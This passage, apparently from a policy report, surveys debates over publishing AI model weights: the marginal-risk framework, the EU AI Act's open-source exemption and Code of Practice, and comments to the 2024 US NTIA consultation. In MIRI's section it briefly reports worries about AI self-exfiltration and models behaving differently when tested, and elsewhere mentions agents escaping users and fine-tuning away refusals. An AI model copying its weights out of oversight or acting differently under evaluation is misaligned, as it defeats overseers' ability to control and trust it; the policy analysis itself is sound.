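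A programme like the one proposed in the GovAI paper, with an independent body choosing who gets access, could meet most of these complaints. An archive could keep retired models available. Neither would answer Millidge's argument about the number of people doing safety research, which rested mostly on amateurs and students, the people least likely to pass vetting. How much that matters depends on how much valuable safety research comes from people who would be rejected. Millidge believed it was a lot and growing, but gave no count. Vetting also did not stop LLaMA from leaking, so the more widely a programme shares weights, the closer it comes to publishing them.

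### The marginal-risk framework

These arguments were mostly about benefits, but a group centred on Stanford and Princeton tried to organize the discussion of harms. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a report on a Columbia University meeting about openness, summarizes the group's earlier brief, whose main advice was to judge open models by their marginal risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues turned this advice into a procedure that borrows from threat modelling in computer security, where an analyst first writes down who might attack what, and how.

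Kapoor and colleagues applied the six-step procedure to one existing study for each of seven kinds of misuse, scoring each step as clear, partial or absent. The table is based on their assessment of a 2023 paper by Hazell on spear phishing, the use of fraudulent emails tailored to a particular victim.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Spear phishing | Score for Hazell's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
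| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | Scammers with little skill plan a campaign and have a model write the emails | Clear |
| Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models | Scammers already do this. The paper gives examples but no estimate of the total harm | Partial |
| Existing defences | What already prevents the harm, and how well | Email services and operating systems filter out suspicious messages. The paper barely examines how well | Absent |
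| Marginal risk | What open models add to this | The paper has no evidence that open models help emails get past the filters | Absent |
| New defences | How easily people could counter the addition | Models can help detect phishing too, but the paper does not settle whether anyone needs more defences | Partial |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions the result depends on | The filters might hold, and writing emails was cheap already. The paper tests neither point | Absent |

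Kapoor and colleagues use email filters as an example of a defence that works whether a person or a model wrote the email. Filters lower the marginal risk but don't necessarily remove it. If a filter stops 99 emails in 100 whoever wrote them, a scammer who can send ten times as many will still reach ten times as many people. An analyst would therefore have to find out whether scammers were limited by writing time or by finding addresses, collecting the money and avoiding the police. The comparison with closed models is also difficult, because a convincing phishing email looks like ordinary business correspondence, and a company monitoring its own API may not recognize a request for one. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about searching code for security flaws, which criminals and honest programmers both do.

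Kapoor and colleagues found six of the seven studies incomplete by this standard. One was GovAI's paper, which they scored on its discussion of malware. Another was the MIT influenza experiment, which they found described the threat clearly, covered existing defences only partially and did not address the rest. The experiment also lacked a control group and had not considered closed models that people had jailbroken or fine-tuned. Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but is insufficient on its own to show that open models had made society less safe. The result also sounds more damning than it is, because they picked one study per topic, did not require that it had set out to compare open models with anything, and in GovAI's case applied a checklist about one threat to a paper that covered a dozen subjects.

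The framework did not automatically favour release. The one complete study, by Thiel and colleagues, found harm. It reported that most computer-generated images of child sexual abuse came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, though photorealistic ones still made up less than 1 percent of what abusers shared on the forums studied. Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar verdict in their own analysis of fake sexual images of real people, judging the marginal risk considerable and the defences weak. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model on photographs of one person, and other people with no technical skill can then use the result, so making such images is much easier than with Photoshop. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders can run the same searches.

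Their paper sets aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative, so it does not address loss of control, the harm that most worried many safety groups. It also does not cover unforeseen dangers. Because it does not weigh risks against benefits, it gives no rule for deciding whether to release a model. The 2026 finding that novices did much better on biology tasks with language models than with only the internet fills part of the gap at the fourth step, at least for work at a computer. But that study compared models with the web, and a government considering restrictions on open weights would also need to know what open models add beyond closed ones.

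### Small increases and late evidence

Kapoor and Narayanan had to explain to readers of their newsletter that "marginal" meant additional, not small. A more serious complaint was that small additions can add up to a large one. Suppose web search gets an amateur 10 percent of the way to a working plan for an attack, and each new open model gets them 3 points further than the last. After ten releases the amateur will be 40 percent of the way there, even though comparing each release with the one before it shows only a small increase.

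David Krueger, a computer scientist who signed the extinction warning, criticized the marginal risk argument in *Marginal risk is BS*, mainly as it applied to companies building frontier models rather than to open weights. He wrote that a laboratory that handles viruses carelessly cannot excuse itself by pointing to another careless laboratory. He added that a developer can shrink its marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed, and that if ten companies each add 1 percent a month, the total grows by 10 percent.

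A commenter replied to Krueger with a hypothetical in which each of three developers has an 80 percent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 10 percent chance of having made it safe. The probability of disaster is then about 89 percent. With two developers it is about 86 percent, so the third adds less than 3 points, and most of the risk comes from the first. Krueger accepted that his own calculation had been too simple. Applied to open weights, the commenter's reasoning suggests being strict about the first model to reach a dangerous ability and relaxed about later ones that match it. But when abilities improve gradually, it is hard to say which release was the first.

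GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* raises similar worries about AI companies that reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if rivals do. Releasing another model of the same kind leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. For instance, the harm must not grow with the number of users, and people must not be able to combine two models to do something that neither could do alone. Downloadable models would often fail the second condition, since nobody can stop a person from running several together.

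One remedy is to measure risk from a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about whether they compared a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Kapoor and colleagues' framework allows either comparison, and even hypothetical ones, so the objection applies more to how people use it than to the framework itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, noted that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others carried on with weaker safeguards. With open weights, it could also lead a developer to withhold a model without protecting anyone, because an equally capable one can already be downloaded. A government probably needs both measurements, the fixed one to see how much risk has changed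 overall and the moving one to see what stopping a particular release would achieve.

Kapoor and colleagues advised governments to consider further measures once research had reduced the uncertainty and shown a significant marginal risk, but their own example of fake sexual images shows that by then it can be too late to control the weights. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022, and users quickly got around its filters. By the time the harm was clear, many image models could run on a phone or a laptop, and Kapoor and colleagues concluded that stopping their spread was generally not feasible. They recommended acting against the websites that distribute models tailored for abuse, and against the images themselves. For biological weapons, they similarly emphasized controls on raw materials and DNA synthesis, which work regardless of what information an attacker has.

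Defenders of open weights also argued that closed models usually reach a new ability first, which would give the world a warning before that ability became free to download. EleutherAI had reasoned this way about GPT-3, and Millidge's whole case depended on open models staying well behind. Millidge would change sides if open models began to lead, or if someone published code for agents that could escape their users and survive on the internet. By the time the second condition was met, it would be too late to act, since nobody could take the code back. A year without disaster from a closed model is also weaker evidence that an open one would be safe than it seems, because the company was filtering requests and closing accounts the whole time.

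Defences may also fail to keep up even with early warning. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a strong presumption in favour of openness and credits it with much of the progress in interpretability. But it predicts that attackers will gain a large advantage over defenders in the long run, as AI speeds up science and leads to new weapons. It argues that people might manage to protect their infrastructure, but human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now.

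## 2023 to 2025: the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

Neither GovAI nor EleutherAI had said how capable a model must be before developers should stop publishing weights, but European legislators had to set a similar threshold as a number. The AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts developers of open models from some of its duties unless the model is among the most powerful. The usual test is the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer can still publish the weights but loses the exemption.

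### What the Act exempts

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is something people use, such as a chatbot, and a model is the component inside it that makes the predictions. Article 2(12), which covers systems, states that the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences", with significant exceptions, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 2*. The exemption ends when someone markets or uses the system for a purpose that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. It also ends if the system does something the Act bans or something that triggers the transparency rules, such as talking to people who may not realize it is a machine.

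Article 53(2) mattered more to safety groups. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for developers of these models. They must keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model and what the results were, and give it to regulators on request. They must also give companies that build on the model the information those companies need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they trained on.

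A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists a further exemption in Article 54(6), which means such developers outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there.

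The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It can also designate a model below that threshold with equivalent abilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The Commission must update the threshold when progress makes it misleading.

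Suppose two developers outside the EU each post a model on Hugging Face, free of charge, with the required information and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A group of universities trained the smaller model with 10²⁴ FLOP, and a large company trained the other with 4 × 10²⁵. Their duties would be:

| Duty | Universities' model (10²⁴ FLOP) | Company's model (4 × 10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
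| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |

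The last three rows are the extra duties that the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists for models above the threshold. A closed model the size of the universities' would have the first five duties but not these three, so below the threshold the exemption spares an open developer some paperwork but no safety tests. Above the threshold, the licence makes no difference to a developer's duties. None of the duties in the table forbids the company from publishing its weights, although the duty to reduce systemic risks might give it a reason not to.

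The universities could lose the exemption if they started charging for technical support. Recital 103, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes developers who make money from a model, including through paid services, though hosting a model on an open repository doesn't count as making money. A company that built recruitment software on the universities' model would have to meet the high-risk rules.

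According to Oxford Law Blogs (2024), the exemption exists because requiring developers to disclose information is pointless once they have published it. The copyright and training-data duties still apply because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* acknowledges, a developer can publish a model and reveal little about its data. A developer can also reveal little about safety testing, since the documentation that open developers are exempt from providing includes evaluation results, and they can qualify for the exemption without publishing any. The reasoning therefore fits Pythia, whose developers published nearly everything, better than it fits weights released with a short description.

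### LAION and the open developers

The Commission's original proposal regulated high-risk uses of AI and covered models only when someone built them into a high-risk system. EU governments, negotiating in the Council, then extended their version to general-purpose systems, including open-source ones. Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) criticized both texts for not treating open-source AI as a separate category. In early 2023 the European Parliament was preparing further duties for "foundation models", its name for large models that others can adapt to many tasks.

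LAION, a non-profit that publishes datasets and models, objected on 28 April 2023 in *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe*. Its dataset of captioned images had helped to train Stable Diffusion, the image generator that became the clearest case of harm from open weights. LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* made much the same case as EleutherAI for outside scrutiny as a safety measure, and argued that Europe would otherwise depend on a few foreign companies.

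LAION asked the EU to exempt open models, where appropriate, from rules meant for models that companies offer as a service, and to keep the Act's requirements in proportion to a model's actual risk. It also asked the EU to build public supercomputers where researchers could test the highest-risk systems under "robust security controls". So even LAION, whose letter had the support of a co-developer of Stable Diffusion and a German industry association of more than 400 companies, accepted that some systems need containment while people study them. The letter did not discuss whether developers should publish the weights afterwards.

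In June 2023 the Parliament and the Council began negotiating the final text. According to Muller and Rebrean's *AIA Trilogue Topics*, the Parliament's opening position exempted open-source components unless someone placed them on the market as part of certain regulated systems. However, the Parliament's text excluded foundation models from the exemption, and a new Article 28b gave their developers a long list of duties.

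In July, EleutherAI, LAION, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and Open Future responded with a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They objected on practical grounds that volunteer projects lack the finished product and the staff with legal knowledge that a quality management system requires. They added that groups that borrow computing power can't measure its energy use, because only the owner of the machines can, and that loose collaborations couldn't promise to keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI itself had been a group of volunteers with no legal entity for nearly three years. The six organizations also thought that paying outside auditors was unnecessary for many models, since anyone could already inspect an open one.

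They proposed two levels of duty rather than a blanket exemption. "That is not to say that openness and transparency are sufficient alone", they wrote. Every foundation model on the market would need transparency, data governance, technical documentation and a risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed a threshold. The AI Office, a new EU body, would set and review that threshold.

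The organizations also wanted legislators to confirm that posting a model's components in a public repository does not count as putting them on the market. Since the lighter duties applied only to models on the market or in service, a group that just uploaded its weights might have avoided even those. The risk assessment they accepted for everyone came from the same clause they had criticized for mentioning independent experts. Still, accepting a threshold in principle was a substantial concession, especially from EleutherAI.

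### What the safety groups asked for

The Future of Life Institute sent legislators its own proposals that same month. In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) defined a general-purpose system as one that can do a wide range of tasks, regardless of how it reaches the market, "including as open-source software". They proposed no exemption for open models and opposed lighter rules for some general-purpose systems than for others, since companies might change how they sold a model to avoid the stricter rules.

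Two of their other proposals would have been very hard for open developers to meet. One would have required independent auditors to certify a general-purpose system before anyone could deploy it. The other, modeled on banks' "know your customer" checks, would have required a developer to find out how its customers planned to use and modify a system, check on them regularly, and "restrict or withdraw access" if it found a risk. A developer that has published weights has no list of customers and cannot withdraw access. Taken literally, the second proposal would probably have stopped anyone from legally publishing the weights of a general-purpose model in Europe.

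Brakel and Uuk may not have intended that. Their reasons concerned companies such as OpenAI and Google, which they described as the best-resourced in the world and able to absorb the cost of audits. They said the customer checks would probably cover only a select number of customers, which fits an API business much better than it fits EleutherAI. They also wanted the AI Office to arrange access to advanced models for vetted researchers, which was close to GovAI's alternative to publishing weights.

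In September 2023, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* proposed a tiered approach in which "requirements are set on models in proportion to their risk potential". The Future Society estimated that about ten developers of cutting-edge general-purpose models would be in the strictest tier and have to meet every requirement. About 14 developers of less general models, including six also in the strictest tier, would face a subset of the requirements. More than 400 companies offering generative AI systems would have even fewer duties.

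The Future Society separated the tiers by how general a model's abilities were. It suggested using training compute until someone found a better measure, because developers know it in advance and it accounts for much of their costs. Its summary mentions measures for "open source governance" but no exemption for open models. Most small open projects would not need one under this kind of scheme, because they would already be outside the strictest tier.

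The proposal closest to the final text came from Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a group working on global catastrophic risks. In October, Bas (2023) proposed in *RCG Position Paper* that the developer of a frontier model should have to comply with the Act "regardless of whether it is provided under free and open source licenses". Bas reasoned that a developer who gives up control of a model needs to be especially confident beforehand that it can't cause unacceptable harm. Bas was willing to accept an exemption for open models behind the frontier, citing the benefits of openness that Seger and colleagues had described.

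Bas suggested an initial threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which only seven models then exceeded, but acknowledged that counting compute has weaknesses. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and some narrow tools, such as models for drug discovery, can be dangerous despite needing little compute. Bas therefore wanted regulators to combine compute with other benchmarks and revise the threshold regularly.

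Bas and the six open-source organizations held similar views on how to treat small open models, and both would have set stricter requirements for the most powerful ones. They still disagreed about where to draw the line and what developers above it should have to do.

In September, two months after signing the July paper, LAION published a second letter, whose supporters included Meta's Yann LeCun. LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) summarizes the letter as a call to "focus regulations on AI's applications, not the foundational technology". Read strictly, that would leave even the most powerful models without duties of their own, although the July paper had accepted some duties for them.

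France, Germany and Italy moved the negotiation in a similar direction in November by arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* calls exempting foundation models "a dangerous misstep" and warns that "voluntary codes of conduct and model cards are weak substitutes for mandatory regulation". (A model card is a short document describing a model.) By then the dispute was over whether there should be any binding rules for models at all, and open source was a smaller part of it.

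In December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models, heavier duties for those with systemic risk, and the exemption for open models below that level. The Future of Life Institute kept the binding rules it had defended but did not get its customer checks. Open developers got more than the July paper had asked for in one respect. The six organizations had offered technical documentation and a risk assessment for every foundation model on the market, but the Act requires neither from open developers below the threshold. Bas got the structure, but the threshold was ten times as high. American legislators were soon arguing over compute thresholds of their own.

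### The Code of Practice and the guidelines

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Before then, the EU produced a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission published guidelines on who has to comply.

People working on the Code had to decide how to apply rules written with hosted services in mind to models that users run on their own computers. One example was the acceptable use policy, a developer's list of things users must not do. In a forum discussion of *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, an Open Source Initiative staff member noted that the third draft made these policies optional for all general-purpose models. The staff member would have accepted an exemption for open models alone, and called such policies "pretty much unenforceable" for models that people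 run locally. Seger and colleagues had made the same point about Llama 2's licence, but used it to argue for keeping some weights private.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, assessed the final Code in July 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that the Code acknowledges how difficult it is to monitor open-weight models after release. It therefore steers their developers towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use the model. This adjustment is sensible, but it relies heavily on safeguards that users can remove. Mistral had reportedly committed to the Code by the time of this assessment.

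The European Commission (2025) also issued guidelines in July on which models count as general-purpose, who becomes responsible after someone modifies one, and what "open source" means. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects a general-purpose model to have at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute, the ability to generate language, images or video, and competence at a wide range of tasks. The compute figure is a guide rather than a strict limit. The open-source exemption matters only for models between that figure and the level, a hundred times higher, at which the Commission presumes systemic risk.

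Someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider only if the change is large. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* gives the threshold as more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, with an adjusted threshold for models with systemic risk. The many businesses that fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes therefore avoid a provider's duties, but so does a person who removes a model's refusals, as Lermen and colleagues did with Llama 2. The original developer's safeguards would no longer work in the modified model, and Europe would have to rely on criminal law and on the rules for particular uses.

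Legislators wrote the exemption before anyone had agreed on a definition of open source, which made defining it awkward. The same Open Source Initiative employee, who had previously worked for the EU, claimed responsibility for creating the exemption and said nobody at the time knew what open-source AI meant. The Act requires the licence to allow access, use, modification and distribution. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence fails that test if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or restricts users above a certain size. Llama 2's licence, which excluded the largest companies, would not qualify, and neither would any later model released on the same terms, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

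The Act's test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's in one respect, because it does not require training code or detailed information about the data. A release can therefore qualify for the EU's exemption even if the Open Source Initiative would not call it open source. Publishing a model's weights is not enough to qualify, however, and the exemption covers only some of the models that safety groups were arguing about.

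### The tiered approach of the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations had already expressed concern about published weights in *AI governance challenges part 3*, which defines proliferation as the rapid spread of cutting-edge models, whether through free access, leaks or theft. *Beyond the Binary* is more favorable to openness and proposes that developers open a model in proportion to how safe they can show it to be.

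Most models could stay open, and nobody would have to withdraw existing ones that a credible standard found to be low-risk. If a frontier model crosses certain danger thresholds but has clear scientific value, its developer would let only researchers whose credentials it had checked download it, as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Others might work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can run experiments without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually be too dangerous for any of these tiers, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

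Özcan and colleagues differ most from Kapoor and colleagues on the burden of proof. Kapoor's group wanted evidence of added risk before governments acted, while Özcan's group would release an advanced model only on credible evidence that its risks can be managed. When the evidence is thin, as it usually is, the first rule tends to lead to publication and the second to delay. People could agree about everything in the biology experiments and still disagree about which rule to use.

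Özcan and colleagues leave government AI safety institutes and experts in fields such as biosecurity to set the danger thresholds that would move a model from one tier to another. Their proposal for checked downloads resembles what Meta tried with LLaMA before the leak, though they want recipients to meet security standards and developers to pay for the upkeep.

Özcan and colleagues illustrate the need for common standards with two models from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published, with few constraints, the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks don't measure the danger Anthropic warned about, so the comparison shows a difference in the companies' behavior more clearly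 than a difference in risk. They also point out that Meta released Llama 4 without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework.

For Europe, they wanted the AI Office's evaluators to develop methods for open-weight models, so that the Act would not produce "a two-tier system" in which closed models face rigorous checks and equally capable open ones hardly any. On paper, the Act rules this out for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It could still happen if developers learned to build dangerous models below that threshold, as Bas had warned they might, and the Commission was slow to designate them. Regulators could also find closed models easier to supervise, because a company runs them as a service that can be inspected.

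### Enforcement from August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission gained full powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's consolidated text from late July 2026, which includes that year's amendments, still contains the exemption for open models.

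These powers work better on closed models. If the Commission orders a company to stop offering a hosted model in Europe, the company can switch it off there. If the weights have been published, the same order could remove only the official download page. A fine of 3 percent of turnover is a serious threat to Meta but less of one to a laboratory with no business in Europe.

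## 2024: the US government's consultation on open weights

When European negotiators agreed on their exemption for open models in December 2023, the United States had only just decided to study the question. Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110, the broad AI order President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Secretary to ask companies, academics and civil society about the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models, and then to send the president a report with recommendations. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that did the work, invited comments in February 2024, with a deadline of 27 March.

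NTIA counted 332 comments, while the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* puts the number at 362. The comments are unusually useful for comparing safety groups because everyone answered the same questions in the same few weeks.

### Which models the order covered

The order was about "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, that had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked in a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they did. The order's examples covered misuse, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control. Models that met these criteria counted even if they had safeguards.

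The size requirement soon looked dated. NTIA excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from the definition, but noted that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. The largest version of Stable Diffusion had only 3 billion parameters. The order therefore did not cover the models used to make sexual images of children and of real people, the harm for which Kapoor and colleagues had found the clearest evidence, though NTIA discussed those models anyway.

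It is also unclear whether any model in 2024 met the requirement for dangerous ability. NTIA called Mixtral 8x7B a dual-use foundation model, yet judged that no existing model helped a would-be weapon maker more than the internet did. In practice it seems to have counted any large open model, which was probably the only workable choice, since the consultation would otherwise have been about models that did not exist. But this meant that two commenters could give opposite advice without necessarily disagreeing, if one had Llama 2 in mind and the other a far more capable model.

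### MIRI and the Center for AI Policy

MIRI (2024) told NTIA that current systems were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe. It was mainly concerned with more capable later models, and wanted to set a precedent that developers would publish their weights only "if one can be confident that this will not cause significant harm".

MIRI was particularly worried about self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its own weights to a place where nobody can monitor it. It wrote that the largest developers might eventually learn to prevent this, but that smaller or more careless groups running a published model would be less likely to. The abilities a model would need to do this, such as finding security flaws or manipulating people, would also be useful to human attackers.

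MIRI described how a developer might become confident enough to publish a model's weights. To check for misuse, testers would improve the model in every feasible way, then try to get it to help with dangerous tasks such as developing a biological weapon. If they got no meaningful help, and had good reason to think they were seeing everything the model could do, the weights might be safe to release. Checking whether a model might cause harm by itself is harder, because it could notice the test and behave differently; MIRI cited Anthropic's new Claude 3 Opus as an early example. MIRI hoped researchers could one day look inside a model and show that it lacked the mechanisms for a dangerous ability, but conceded that someone with the weights could add the ability by fine-tuning.

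MIRI also said that nobody could currently establish the true limits of what a model can do. If so, no developer could meet MIRI's standard for a model powerful enough to raise safety concerns, and current models met it only because they were so weak. MIRI would probably have accepted this, since it considered the available safety methods badly inadequate for powerful models.

MIRI was less concerned about the models available at the time. It called how much outside researchers learn from open weights an important consideration "in favor of current models being made more open". For later models, it wanted the government to fund limited access to their internals, for instance through the National AI Research Resource, a proposed programme to give researchers computing power. The comment did not ask for the halt to AI development that MIRI now wants.

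The order had also used a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European one, to identify advanced models. MIRI thought this was temporarily adequate for deciding which developers should share safety information, because the compute needed to reach a given ability was halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching the ability of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later, and the new model would fall below the threshold. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to lower the threshold quickly and to set it according to forecasts.

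MIRI also cited the companies' own policies to support its case. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework require stronger security and safeguards as models become more dangerous. Nobody can enforce those protections once weights are published, so MIRI concluded that a company following either policy would have to keep the weights of a sufficiently powerful model private. Anthropic has since said that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". That is compatible with MIRI's conclusion, since a company can decline to publish its own weights without asking the government to stop others from publishing theirs.

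The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) mainly recommends that the government get better at predicting when developers will build highly capable AI, and that it prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. This resembles MIRI's position, but the restriction on weights would apply only after someone had classified a model as high-risk, whereas MIRI's standard keeps any model private if it hasn't been properly tested.

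### Johns Hopkins and biological models

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* concentrated on pandemics. The center, which researches biosecurity, wanted the government to give priority to models that could substantially help someone make a virus that could start a pandemic, whether by recreating an extinct virus, reproducing one that now exists only in laboratories, or designing a new one.

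It was concerned about biological design tools as well as language models. These are trained on data such as DNA sequences and can propose new molecules. One of them, Evo, has 7 billion parameters, which put it below the order's limit. Evo's developers had left out of its training data the viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. But they published the weights, and less than a month later someone had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which do infect humans. The center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous ability is "far from final" once the weights are public. (Adeno-associated viruses are not known to cause disease and are common in gene therapy, so the danger here lay in how easy the change was.)

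The center accepted that small studies, including RAND's, had found that language models gave people planning attacks no statistically significant advantage. But it noted that none of them had compared models trained on virology papers with the internet alone, or tested language models combined with biological design tools. Laboratory skill might also matter less in future, because researchers can now pay to use some automated laboratories remotely.

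One of the studies was OpenAI's own. OpenAI (2024) told NTIA that GPT-4 posed "no significant marginal risk" of helping people create biological threats. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that experts with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on all five measures in the same study, though not by a statistically significant amount, and took this as a sign of what later models might do. Both readings are defensible, because a small study can easily miss a real effect, and a run of small improvements is weak evidence of one.

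The center proposed export controls, which the Commerce Department already uses to restrict biological weapons technology. Despite the name, these can cover software and information shared within the United States, so the department might be able to use them to stop people from posting a model's weights online. The center admitted that earlier attempts to control software this way were "a cautionary tale". The Australia Group, through which countries coordinate such controls, also exempts software in the public domain, so its members would probably have to change their rules to cover published weights. The center wanted the government to prepare narrow controls for models with dangerous biological abilities, but said it was not suggesting that the government impose any yet.

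In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the security think tank CNAS, Withers (2024) argued that open weights let Chinese laboratories download models that US export controls on chips might prevent them from training. Withers suggested that the United States might encourage the spread of models near or slightly ahead of China's but discourage that of the most advanced ones.

### EleutherAI, The Future Society and the allies

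EleutherAI told NTIA that restrictions would be costly and bring comparatively little benefit, according to the Open Source Initiative. It argued that open models give more control to people who know the setting where a model will be used, such as a hospital or a benefits office. These people can limit what the model does, monitor its internal behaviour and search its training data for signs that it is unsafe for their purpose.

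EleutherAI's Stella Biderman also signed a comment by researchers mostly from Stanford and Princeton, which Stanford HAI (2024) published. All the signatories signed in a personal capacity. The researchers said there was too little evidence for a decisive recommendation, and that anyone who claimed open models were uniquely dangerous had to show how they differed from search engines, Wikipedia, open-source software and closed models. They warned that making developers liable for what others do with a model could deter them from publishing, since they cannot easily control how it is used. Gopal and colleagues had proposed roughly that kind of liability five months earlier. The researchers still called concern about misuse warranted, asked for more public money for research and suggested that developers might have to disclose more.

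The Future Society asked the government to define categories such as "high-risk" and "unacceptable-risk" and to link evaluation results to particular safety measures. It also worried that very strict policies would concentrate the market. Without competition, it argued, companies might do less about transparency, safety and accountability, and the government would find it harder to monitor risks and gather evidence for policy.

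The main letter from the allied organizations reached Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo two days before the deadline. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology had drafted it, and the signatories included the Open Source Initiative, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Federation of American Scientists. They warned against broad export controls on general-purpose models and asked the government to judge open models by their marginal risk. They also conceded that openness might sometimes make AI more dangerous. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security quoted this concession in its own comment. It agreed that openness brings large benefits, and partly for that reason wanted any controls to be narrow.

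In a separate comment, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) focused more on power. If a few companies ran all the leading models, it wrote, they would decide what knowledge and expression people could get from the technology. Businesses it had interviewed said that closed developers kept changing their models and terms, which made it hard to keep products working. It admitted that openness does not eliminate market power, since Google had strengthened its position with the open-source Android and Chrome. It also thought the government might have to tailor any rules to the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

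*Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) objected to treating models as simply open or closed. The Future of Life Institute took the same view, telling NTIA that supposedly open systems lie "across a spectrum of access" with different benefits and risks. MLCommons, whose AI safety working group includes companies that publish weights and companies that do not, wanted developers to stay free to publish them because open models help outsiders develop safety benchmarks.

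### OpenAI's position

OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, said it wanted both open and closed releases. It had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing the full weights after it watched for misuse and saw no significant amount. It kept GPT-3 behind an API partly so that it could restrict access if something went wrong. As an example, it described working with Microsoft to disrupt government-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines and OpenAI might never have known.

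OpenAI thought developers should test for catastrophic risks when a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more to make, whether or not they plan to publish it. Those planning to publish should, in its view, also test what a malicious person could turn the model into by fine-tuning, as the GovAI paper had recommended. OpenAI opposed expecting such tests for cheaper ones, because these models seemed much less likely to be dangerous and testing might take up a large part of their developers' budgets.

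OpenAI also expected the abilities of the best closed models to spread eventually, whatever any one company did. It suggested that a developer that discovered a severe danger could warn the operators of power grids or hospitals, or limit access to the model at first, to give them time to prepare. Security researchers do something similar when they delay publishing a software flaw until others have fixed it. OpenAI had a commercial interest in keeping its best models private, but the suggestion is useful even to someone who distrusts the company's motives, because it does not depend on stopping other developers.

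### Whether the groups disagreed about the present

The groups' advice looks like this:

| Group | Main concern | Current models | Future models |
|---|---|---|---|
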